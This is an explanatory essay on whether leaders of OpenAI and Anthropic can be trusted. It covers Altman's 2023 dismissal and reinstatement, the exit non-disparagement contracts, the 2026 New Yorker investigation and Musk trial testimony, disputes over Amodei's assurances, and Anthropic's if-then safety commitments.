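# Can the leaders of frontier AI companies be trusted? The debate in the AI safety community since November 2023

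## What happened at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, and why did it put its leaders' honesty in question?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, writers and funders who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Much of its debate takes place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the EA Forum, the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Some members work for, or have helped govern, the frontier AI companies (also called labs), which train the most capable models. Since November 2023 the community has argued over how far to believe the people who run these companies. The argument started with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

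Many readers followed events through the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who posted long, running accounts on his own site and on LessWrong. These combine official statements, leaks and other people's reactions with his own judgments. Mowshowitz worries that AI could kill everyone, and this shows in his writing. But he quotes at length and marks his corrections, so the posts are a fairly good record of what the AI safety community knew and when.

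### A board with one real power

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 they wanted billions of dollars for computing, and OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit company that could take investment but would be controlled by the nonprofit's board. Returns were capped, at 100 times the original investment for first-round investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits everyone. Investors and staff signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company.

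The directors therefore had no duty to make money for anyone. They could hire and dismiss the chief executive and choose new directors, but they had few milder ways to influence the company, since they did not run it from day to day. In the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors.

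### Five days in November 2023

On the afternoon of Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman on a video call to which it had not invited Brockman. OpenAI (2023) explained the decision in one sentence, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in their work. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he then quit the company.

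A chief executive can lack candour without lying, by withholding what people need to know to judge their conduct. The board's sentence left open whether it was accusing Altman of lying or of keeping quiet, and the directors did not clarify it. Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* that Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, had one minute's warning of Altman's removal, and that the only other person known to have heard beforehand was Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board made interim chief executive.

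Other people offered explanations instead. Sutskever told staff that the board had been doing its duty to the mission, which some of them took to mean that OpenAI was moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then ruled out malfeasance, finance and safety as reasons for Altman's dismissal and cited "a breakdown in communication". Casey Newton, in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, thought that together these statements nearly exonerated Altman, because a mere misunderstanding did not seem to be a reason to dismiss him.

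Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to bring Altman back and resign. The directors let two deadlines pass. On Sunday night they replaced Murati, who was by then trying to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there, and Microsoft told OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for all of them.

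That offer made the employees' letter a stronger threat. The signatories said they might leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated the two men, and they complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations. Mowshowitz's first count was 505 signatories out of 770 employees. By the end of Monday, 747 had signed, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, whom Fortune (2023) described as the board's supposed ringleader, also signed, which meant calling for his own resignation as a director. He wrote that he had never meant to harm OpenAI.

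The signatories were especially angry that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Several LessWrong readers thought this was true. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would merge with a like-minded organisation, even for no payout, to avoid a dangerous race. But it was a disastrous thing to tell people whose savings and careers were tied to the company.

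Overnight on 21 to 22 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new board that also included Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Of the directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Taylor promised an independent review, and OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

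### From "no villains" to a fight for control

Mowshowitz wrote "Facts from a Weekend" on the Monday after Altman's removal, before anyone knew how it would end. He called the removal "massively botched" and argued that the directors either had good reasons, which they needed to share, or had none. He also wrote that there were "no villains", only people under stress with very different information. He did not think this was a simple contest between the cautious and the reckless, because Altman had signed a public statement on extinction risk and had helped design the structure that let the board remove him.

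Two days later, Mowshowitz revised his account. In "The Battle of the Board" he argued that Altman and the directors had been fighting for control of OpenAI and that Altman had started it. He drew on new reporting from The New York Times about a dispute between Altman and Toner. In October Toner had co-written an academic paper that compared OpenAI's signals of caution unfavourably with those of its rival Anthropic. Altman rebuked her, arguing that any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight while regulators are investigating the company, and then tried to remove her from the board. Altman and Brockman already held two of the six seats. Mowshowitz reasoned that with Toner gone, Altman could have filled the board with allies, so the directors had to act at once or lose their power to do so.

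More newspaper and magazine reports followed in December, and Mowshowitz titled his post about them "Leaks Confirm the Story". The most serious allegation was that Altman, speaking to directors one at a time, had falsely told some of them that others wanted Toner out. The directors found this out by comparing what he had told them. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that he admitted he had been "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone. Mowshowitz thought that lying to directors to change who sits on the board was the one offence that left them no choice.

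Mowshowitz also stressed a smaller episode, which he considered a clear case of Altman saying something untrue. On the Friday of his firing, Altman assured the directors that he would support an interim chief executive, but within hours he was fighting them. A reader objected that Altman had got on well with both interim chiefs and had never promised to support the board. The episode seems weak evidence in any case, since someone who has just been fired may sincerely promise to cooperate and then change his mind.

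Readers raised a better objection to the "act now or lose" reading. They asked why the four directors, out of six, who were willing to dismiss Altman could not instead have removed him from the board and kept him as chief executive, added new directors, or publicly supported Toner. The reply was that the majority was much less secure than it looked, as Sutskever showed by changing sides within three days. That explains why the directors hurried, but it does less to explain why they stayed silent afterwards. Mowshowitz could only guess that, with no single damning incident to show, they may have expected the public to judge a list of ten incidents by the weakest one.

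Altman's dismissal had less to do with safety than many people assumed at the time. Shear, who had asked about the reasons before taking the job, wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". His statement is limited evidence because, according to Mowshowitz, the directors never fully explained their reasons to him either. Fuller evidence comes from a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which Taylor and Summers commissioned and which ended in March 2024. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI released, they found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or what the company had told investors and customers.

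Much of this review supported Altman's defenders. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared full confidence in him and gave him back his seat. But his critics could point to the lawyers' findings that the dismissal was within the board's discretion and that the "not consistently candid" statement accurately gave the board's reasons. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor also told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith.

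The summary establishes that the directors really did think Altman had not been candid, but it contains no finding on whether they were right. OpenAI did not publish the report itself. Ruling out safety as a reason for the board's decision helps Altman less than it might appear to, because it leaves a lack of candor as the only charge against him.

### The departures of 2024

On 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released its model GPT-4o, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike resigned immediately afterwards. The two had led the Superalignment team, whose job was to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The opening post of the LessWrong thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* described their reasons as "unclear (as usual when safety people leave OpenAI)".

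Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI: Exodus*, counted seven safety researchers who had left in six months. The Superalignment team had numbered about twenty. He also asked three chatbots to each name the ten people who had mattered most to OpenAI's work on AGI safety, and found that more than 70 per cent of those named had left. A reader then asked one of the chatbots the same question about capabilities work (making models more powerful), and found that 60 per cent of those named had left. OpenAI had therefore been losing prominent people of every kind, so the number of safety departures proves rather little.

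The reasons they gave are better evidence, and those reasons varied. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. William Saunders, who had resigned from Superalignment in February, would not comment. OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Fortune, 2024), and he gave his own account in June. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had quit because he no longer expected the company to behave responsibly as AGI came near. Three days after resigning, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

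Leike's complaint about computing power could be checked against a public promise. In July 2023 OpenAI had pledged to give Superalignment 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune's sources said that the team never came close to getting it and that the leadership repeatedly turned down its requests. The pledge arguably left OpenAI free to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: Fallout* (2024), dismissed that reading as nonsense and called the promise a lie. Calling it a lie goes further than the evidence, because a company can make a promise in good faith and then break it. But OpenAI had neither explained the shortfall nor offered to make up for it, and it had already dissolved the team.

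Altman agreed with Leike that there was "a lot more to do". In a longer statement, he and Brockman cited the company's calls for international governance, its work before releasing GPT-4 and its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities. They said it would be fine if safety work delayed releases, but they did not mention the 20 per cent.

### The exit contracts

In the same week, Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, showed why former staff had said so little. OpenAI had been making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them for life from criticising the company, even on the basis of public information, and from revealing that the agreements existed.

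"Exodus", drawing on Piper's reporting, describes how the mechanism began on an employee's first day. The joining papers required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within sixty days or forfeit their units of the company's future profits, including vested units, which they had already earned. Many people at OpenAI earned more in these units than in salary. Lawyers normally understand a general release as a waiver of legal claims, and few recruits gave the requirement much thought. They found out only when they left that OpenAI's version contained the ban on criticism. OpenAI kept leverage even over those who signed, because they could sell their units only at sales that OpenAI hosted, and OpenAI could shut them out. As far as Piper's sources knew, everyone had signed until Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk units that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

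Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the clause should not have been in any document. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he wrote. He apologised, said the team had been correcting the paperwork for about a month, and invited former staff to contact him.

Piper then published documents that cast doubt on Altman's claim that he hadn't known. Altman had signed the incorporation papers that gave the company its powers to cancel equity, and Lightcap had signed exit papers with the threatening language as late as 29 April, although OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February. OpenAI had also given some departing employees seven days to sign and discouraged one from taking time to consult a lawyer. Mowshowitz concluded that the executives must have known, though he granted that no chief executive reads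 every legal document. Altman could have signed a long set of incorporation papers without reading them. So he may not have known, but he would have had to remain unaware through years of departures in which the company put the same threat to everyone who left. Another defence was that OpenAI had never carried out the threat, but it had hardly needed to, since people signed.

OpenAI then changed the policy. It wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and released people from existing non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. Several former employees confirmed that they had received the letter. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to go further, because the letter was probably not binding and the company still controlled who could sell their units.

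After the affair, former OpenAI employees' silence about Altman no longer counted as evidence of his honesty. Before May 2024, one could argue that if he were as slippery as the old board implied, some of the many people who had left would have said so. In June, current and former lab employees published an open letter asking for a protected way to raise safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* covered the letter as part of the same fallout.

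### What the directors had not known

At the end of May, Toner gave the explanation that the board had withheld in November. She said on a podcast that Altman had for years withheld information from the directors, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied to them outright. An EA Forum post, *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member): We learned about ChatGPT*, reproduced her examples. She said the board was not told in advance about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, she said, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after her paper came out, he lied to other directors to push her off the board.

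These charges differ a lot in weight. Mowshowitz asked for clarification and confirmed in *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* (2024) that the charge about ChatGPT and the fund was that Altman withheld information, not that he lied. He did not think the ChatGPT episode was grave on its own, because hardly anyone at OpenAI had expected the launch to matter. He thought the fund was worse. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI, so the board could claim a majority without a financial interest only by counting Altman, who held no equity. If the fund gave him a financial interest, the board no longer had that majority. According to a LessWrong commenter, Altman explained that he had put the fund in his name to save paperwork and had forgotten to transfer it. Toner gave few details about the safety processes, although false information about them would bear most directly on the board's purpose.

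Toner said that Altman always had an innocent explanation, but that he had given so many that the directors had stopped believing them. She said that two executives had come to the board in October with screenshots, describing "psychological abuse" and saying that he was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI, though they had since tried to take this back. The directors had told almost nobody of their plans because they expected Altman to fight them if he found out. Toner also said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had fired him. Its co-founder Paul Graham contradicted her, saying that he had only asked Altman to choose between that job and OpenAI, and that Altman chose OpenAI.

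The new board did not address Toner's examples individually. Taylor said he was disappointed that she kept revisiting the matter, and cited the WilmerHale review and the 95 per cent of staff who had wanted Altman back. He and Summers then wrote in The Economist, "We do not accept the claims", and said they had found Altman forthcoming in their own dealings with him. Readers quoted the passage on LessWrong under *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, and one replied that it was beside the point, since the question was what Altman had told the previous board. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, took a middle position. He thought the directors meant well and did not deserve hatred, but that the problems were not bad enough to justify dismissing Altman and that, having dismissed him, they owed everyone a convincing explanation. The New Yorker's later investigation and the Musk trial reopened the factual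 dispute.

### Two lessons

Toner said that Altman had been the board's main source of information about the company. Readers concluded that a board in that position cannot know when to dismiss its chief executive, because it cannot tell a full answer from a partial one unless the missing information appears elsewhere, such as on Twitter. An omission can mislead the board about as much as a lie. Toner's specific charges remained contested in mid-2024, but this conclusion depends only on the board's reliance on Altman for information, so it could hold even if some of her other charges were false.

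The other issue was the board's power to dismiss Altman. The directors had the legal right to do so, as WilmerHale confirmed, but it meant little once the staff and investors had taken his side. There was also a financial reason to back him, since a share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion was weeks away. One reader of "Facts from a Weekend" concluded that whenever a nonprofit lab tries to slow down, some giant company will offer to hire all its staff. Toner said that fear also played a part, because people knew Altman to retaliate. Newton believed that the board would have lost however well it explained itself, while Mowshowitz and Achiam put more of the blame on the lack of an explanation. The directors never tried to explain themselves, so the events of November 2023 can't show who was right. On the EA Forum, under *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, someone asked what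 had gone wrong and whether Anthropic could still learn from it. The reply was that perhaps nothing had gone wrong, and people had done what they could in a hard situation.

Mowshowitz later suggested that the two failures were connected. He thought that if former employees had been free to speak that November, they might have given the examples that the directors would not, and the dismissal might not have been reversed. OpenAI has since restructured, but according to its *Our structure*, a nonprofit foundation still appoints the operating company's directors and can replace them at any time.

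## What later evidence bears on whether the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic tell the truth?

By mid-2024 the case against Altman rested largely on Toner's account, which OpenAI's new board had rejected. In the spring of 2026 a magazine investigation and a lawsuit added internal documents and sworn testimony. By then people in the AI safety community were asking similar questions about Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff had founded. Many in the community had expected Anthropic to be the more trustworthy company.

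### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 The New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future — Can He Be Trusted?" by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They had worked on it for over a year and talked to more than a hundred people, including Altman. They also had internal OpenAI documents, which according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* included seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled for the board. One of his memos opens with a list of things he said Altman did in "a consistent pattern", and the first item, Tech Brew reported, is "Lying". Amodei, once OpenAI's head of research, had written in his private notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

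Both men later founded their own AI companies, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) noted, so what they say about Altman today calls for some caution. But they wrote these papers while they were still his colleagues, which makes the papers better evidence than a rival's later recollections.

The memos also largely settle whether the directors were hiding one terrible secret, as outsiders wondered in November 2023. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview about the article, Marantz said that no single incident was decisive. There were many smaller ones, which together convinced Sutskever that Altman should not be in charge of AGI. Mowshowitz had guessed as much at the time.

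One of these incidents dates from before Anthropic existed. Altman called in Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, and accused them of working against him. He named another executive as his source. When that executive joined them and denied having said it, Altman denied having named him. Farrow and Marantz heard this from someone who was there. The account closely resembles the most serious allegation of 2023, that Altman falsely told some directors that others wanted Toner out. In both cases people say they caught him by comparing what he had told them, and two such accounts from different years are stronger evidence than either alone.

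Farrow and Marantz also reported that OpenAI's top executives had once considered a plan to sell AGI to the highest international bidder, playing the United States, China and Russia off against each other. Some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time, and nothing came of it. The story is stronger evidence about the executives' judgment than about their honesty, although the plan is hard to reconcile with how they had recruited researchers, by presenting themselves as the people who would put safety first.

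The evidence about Y Combinator is less clear. Toner's claim that it had fired Altman looked weak in 2024, because Paul Graham contradicted her. Farrow and Marantz, relying on several of the firm's founders and partners and on documents from the time, reported that Altman's departure was not entirely mutual, and that Graham had told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time". In posts collected in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man*, Graham again insisted that nobody had removed Altman. He remembered making a narrower remark, that Altman had told him all the partners were happy and so was "either out of touch or lying to us". He added that Altman's successor had made the same mistake. If Graham's memory is right, the remark is fairly mild, but as Daring Fireball pointed out, he did not take the chance to say that he considers Altman honest.

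Altman conceded to the reporters that he had been a people pleaser, and said he had changed over time. A few days after the article came out, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He responded to both in a statement that TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quoted at length. He wrote that he regretted how he had behaved in his dispute with the old board and his habit of avoiding conflict, which he said had hurt both him and the company. He apologised to people he had hurt but did not say that he had lied to them.

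Farrow came to think that Altman is not a villain and probably believes what he says when he says it. He also found that rivals, including intermediaries of Elon Musk, were spreading lurid stories about Altman's private life, and months of checking produced no evidence for them. That is a good reason to distrust industry gossip about Altman. Farrow's view of Altman's character is kinder than Sutskever's, but it gives people little more reason to rely on his word. If Altman sincerely tells two people incompatible things, at least one of them will still make plans based on something false.

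### What people said under oath

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted control of the company and was now trying to damage a competitor of his own firm, xAI. The trial lasted three weeks in April and May 2026 in Oakland, California. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, so they called the people who had dismissed him to testify.

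Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said he then signed the letter demanding Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, CBS News reported. By this account, he was not retracting his accusation when he changed sides in 2023, though it had looked that way. Toner testified that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than on a single cause.

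Mira Murati's testimony may matter most. She said in her deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models for safety before release. This was incorrect, and when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", Futurism reported. In 2024 Toner had given few details to support her charge that Altman misinformed the directors about safety processes. Murati gave a specific example under oath, and she was a senior executive who had worked closely with Altman and had no part in Toner's quarrel. However, her answer is only her judgment of what he believed, and he could have misunderstood the lawyers.

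Altman's answers were mostly general. He said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, according to Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco in *'Are you completely trustworthy?'*. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that when asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. That answer is weak evidence about his honesty, since most honest people would have to give it too.

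Altman won on 18 May. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, AP reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit was three years, Goldman wrote in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict is therefore not evidence about Altman's honesty. A ruling on the merits might not have been much better evidence, because Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which a jury could have decided without deciding whether Altman misled his board. Musk promised to appeal.

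### Did Amodei promise that Anthropic would not push the frontier?

Anthropic originally argued in public that it should build powerful models because safety researchers needed them to work on. In March 2023 Amodei said on a podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build far bigger models than anyone else. In private he seems to have gone further. After talking to him, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. The pseudonymous writer Gwern spoke with Amodei in October 2022 and took him to mean that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only its second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first.

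Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, fitted that policy. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, did not fit it. Anthropic advertised that the model outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks, and said the company was pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities.

Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, raised the matter with several Anthropic employees at a social event. Some told him that this had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the company's de facto priority a couple of years earlier. Arnold later regretted letting the conversation move on. He wrote out the explanations he thought people should consider:

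- Moskovitz and Gwern read more into Amodei's words than a reasonable listener would have.
- Amodei expressed himself badly, perhaps understandably, in a way that was bound to confuse people.
- He changed his mind, which makes this closer to a broken commitment, and makes later denials that there was one closer to lies.
- He chose vague words that would reassure an important backer without committing him to anything.
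- He lied to both of them.
- He was deceiving or confusing himself.

Arnold argued that on every explanation except the first, people should be more sceptical of Amodei's other reassurances. He thought people could decide how to interpret Amodei's words without judging his character. Even an accidental misunderstanding seemed serious to him when the speaker was raising huge sums to build something dangerous.

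This seems right, but which statements deserve more scepticism depends on what happened between Amodei and Moskovitz. If Amodei lied, then even his statements of plain fact, such as how a model did on a safety test, deserve much less trust when he needs something from the listener. If he meant what he said and later changed his mind, his factual statements are as trustworthy as before, and the episode shows only that his plans are not promises. If he merely spoke loosely, asking him to put his assurances in writing would fix most of the problem. Arnold's argument supports getting assurances in writing, but it doesn't by itself support disbelieving everything.

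The employees' version also doesn't quite fit the list, because Arnold's "changed his mind" entry treats the original statement as something like a commitment. The employees described an intention, which a company can drop without breaking its word. But Anthropic's leaders knew that people had invested in the company and joined it partly because of such statements. Being candid would have meant telling those people when the intention changed.

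Amodei's listeners may have read too much into what he said. Moskovitz and Gwern reported much the same impression, but Gwern described his only after Moskovitz's had become public, so the reports are not fully independent. They get some support from the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that in 2019, at OpenAI, Amodei argued for scaling up language models as fast as possible while not releasing them immediately. A policy of building at the frontier and holding back the best model would have been consistent with that position. He probably told people something of this kind, but it is much less clear that he promised it.

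### "Anthropic is untrustworthy"

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, a persistent critic of Anthropic, collected this dispute and many others in a LessWrong post titled "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy". He accused Anthropic's leaders of telling different people different things, lobbying against regulation they claimed to want, and quietly weakening the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules. He asked employees to put hard questions to their leaders and to consider stopping work on capabilities. His evidence is much stronger for some charges than for others.

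Some employees leaving Anthropic signed severance agreements with secret non-disparagement terms like OpenAI's, though without the threat to vested equity. Anthropic did not address the agreements publicly until July 2024, two months after the scandal at OpenAI, when Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he knew of them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then acknowledged that their routine use conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic had recently been removing the terms and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it.

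McCandlish also expressed regret that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point". Habryka called this a straightforward lie, because the agreements he had seen explicitly required secrecy. Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his own agreement had been explicit and said that Anthropic had since released him from it. McCandlish's sentence could be literally true if other agreements were vaguer, but it still misled readers about what Nanda and others had signed, in a statement meant to put the matter right.

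Another charge concerns Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. He wrote publicly that New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI safety, might bring multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations and so posed "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and its sponsor, Alex Bores, told Clark publicly that the claim was misleading. Samin called it a lie. The claim seems plainly wrong. It is an inference that Clark knew this, but a plausible one, since he was head of policy.

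The lobbying charge is harder to judge. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that the law should require testing and audits of AI models. A year later California's legislators were considering SB 1047, a bill that would have made frontier developers write and follow safety plans. Anthropic asked them to change it so that the state could act against a company only when a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It argued that the field was too young to have established best practices, and a spokesperson said the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety. The two positions don't prove bad faith, because someone can want mandatory testing and still think a particular bill is bad. Samin, relying on unnamed sources, went further and claimed that Anthropic had tried to kill the bill and had behaved better than its competitors only because of pressure from its own staff. Zac Hatfield-Dodds,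 a member of Anthropic's Alignment team, called both claims false. He said the company had been trying to replace a strong bill that could not pass with a weaker one that could, but the governor vetoed the bill anyway.

Samin also relied on unnamed sources for the claims that Anthropic representatives privately opposed binding safety policies in Europe, that Clark pressed a congressman in December 2024 to override state AI laws, and that a former FTX executive had understood Amodei in the same way as Moskovitz. He said he had reviewed supporting documents in some cases, and he marked at least one claim as speculative because he could not confirm it with several sources. He deleted a quotation from an Anthropic employee after a reader pointed out that it was Arnold's recollection of a conversation. These are good habits, but they don't let readers check the claims. One commenter noted that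 the story about Clark would look different if the congressman had already been planning such a law and Clark was only discussing it with him.

Hatfield-Dodds, who defended Anthropic, also relied on evidence that readers could not check. He wrote that he had a lot of non-public information that pointed to a different conclusion, that some of the allegations came from people he knew to have lied about Anthropic, and that he kept a written list of things that would make him resign. A reader replied that without sharing the information, he was in effect asking people to defer to his judgment.

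### Does "untrustworthy" mean anything?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that someone should collect them in one place. But he thought calling the company "untrustworthy" was nearly useless unless Samin said whether he was comparing it with other AI labs, companies in general, or people in general. He also thought Samin had ignored the obvious possibility that leaders sometimes need to change their minds. He advised people to treat Samin's post as a set of links and discard most of the interpretation. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. Because OpenAI competes with Anthropic, it isn't obvious that the shares would bias him towards defending Anthropic, though they might make him warier of attacks on AI companies generally.

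Several people replied that a standard was easy to supply. They said Anthropic had made explicit statements and then acted against them, so the practical question was whether to expect it to keep its commitments once it had an incentive to break them. Another commenter thought it was a mistake to talk about trusting a company at all, because different people in it influence different decisions. But the commenter also wrote that Anthropic's leaders were less committed to truthfulness than people on LessWrong tend to be, and that many of the staff believed them too readily.

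Samin replied in his post to the point about changing minds. He argued that if Anthropic's leaders were just learning, their views would move in all directions, like a random walk, but they consistently moved towards making the company less cautious. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a single honest change of view, such as coming to believe that a company which falls behind loses all its influence, would lead to many decisions in the same direction. Outsiders should still expect the next change to be in that direction too, whatever the motive.

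An OpenAI employee defended both companies. He was glad that Anthropic existed, because he didn't want his own employer to have a monopoly, and he thought much of the criticism of both rested on "unrealistic and naive world views". He wrote that leaders at every lab had revised their opinions as the field changed. For example, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected never to have more than 200 employees. A commenter objected that companies in financial auditing and some safety-critical industries are reliable, because they go bankrupt if they lose people's trust. The commenter thought AI companies have less reason to be reliable because they face no such penalty.

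### Are they candid about the danger?

People also accuse the leaders of these companies of both overstating and understating the dangers of AI to the public. Cynics suspect them of exaggerating to make their products sound impressive or to get regulators to shut out smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the fears are older than the companies. In October 2013, before either company existed and when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a debate about the risk from superintelligence that ran to 62 pages in transcript. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried on a podcast about an arms race between labs. Alexander also pointed to people with no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction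 or something similarly bad.

This convincingly answers the cynics, at least about Amodei, but not the people who think he plays the danger down. Samin complained that Anthropic's leaders and staff say at AI safety events that a global slowdown would be good, but that the company does not say so loudly or lobby for it. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should assume AI might prove very hard to control until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Yet in July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that there would be no way to control the technology. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was still complaining about Amodei's interview answers in November 2026. Amodei could have been sincerely afraid in 2013 and be less frank about it now that he has investors and customers. He could also be less afraid. One participant in the argument over Samin's post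 took roughly that view, writing that Anthropic's leaders worry much less about misaligned AI than he does and that this has nothing to do with honesty.

Samin's complaint has also become dated. Alexander noted that by October 2026 the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much more dire and included calls for companies to coordinate to slow AI progress. That is close to what Samin said Anthropic would not say in public.

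The argument from dates is weaker for Altman. His early warnings helped him found OpenAI and recruit researchers who feared what they might build, so he had something to gain from them from the start. Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman once wrote that AI might wipe out humanity if its goals diverged from ours, and now uses the same term, the alignment problem, for things like social media feeds that waste people's time. "Either you were lying then or you're lying now," Marantz said. His interviewer suggested that research might have made Altman less alarmed, which would be an honest reason for the change, but according to Marantz it isn't the one Altman gives.

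## Can a company's own rules and boards stand in for trust in its leaders?

People who can't tell whether a leader is being candid can ask for rules that bind him either way, or for a board that can overrule him. OpenAI's board tried to overrule Altman in November 2023 and lost. Anthropic offered both a published safety policy and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that appoints some of its directors. The worry is that both protections amount to "trust us" governance, in which a company's safety conduct still depends on its leaders' judgment because they can change or ignore the rules.

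### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on if-then commitments, in which a company states in advance what safeguards it will have in place if a model reaches a certain capability threshold. The threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards might include filters that block dangerous requests and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. The company tests its models against the threshold. If a model reaches it before the safeguards are ready, the company pauses training or holds the model back.

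People who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a promise. Someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away doesn't expect it to restrict the company until then. The promise also gives the company a reason to build safeguards early, and it settles the question of pausing before competitors and investors make a pause difficult.

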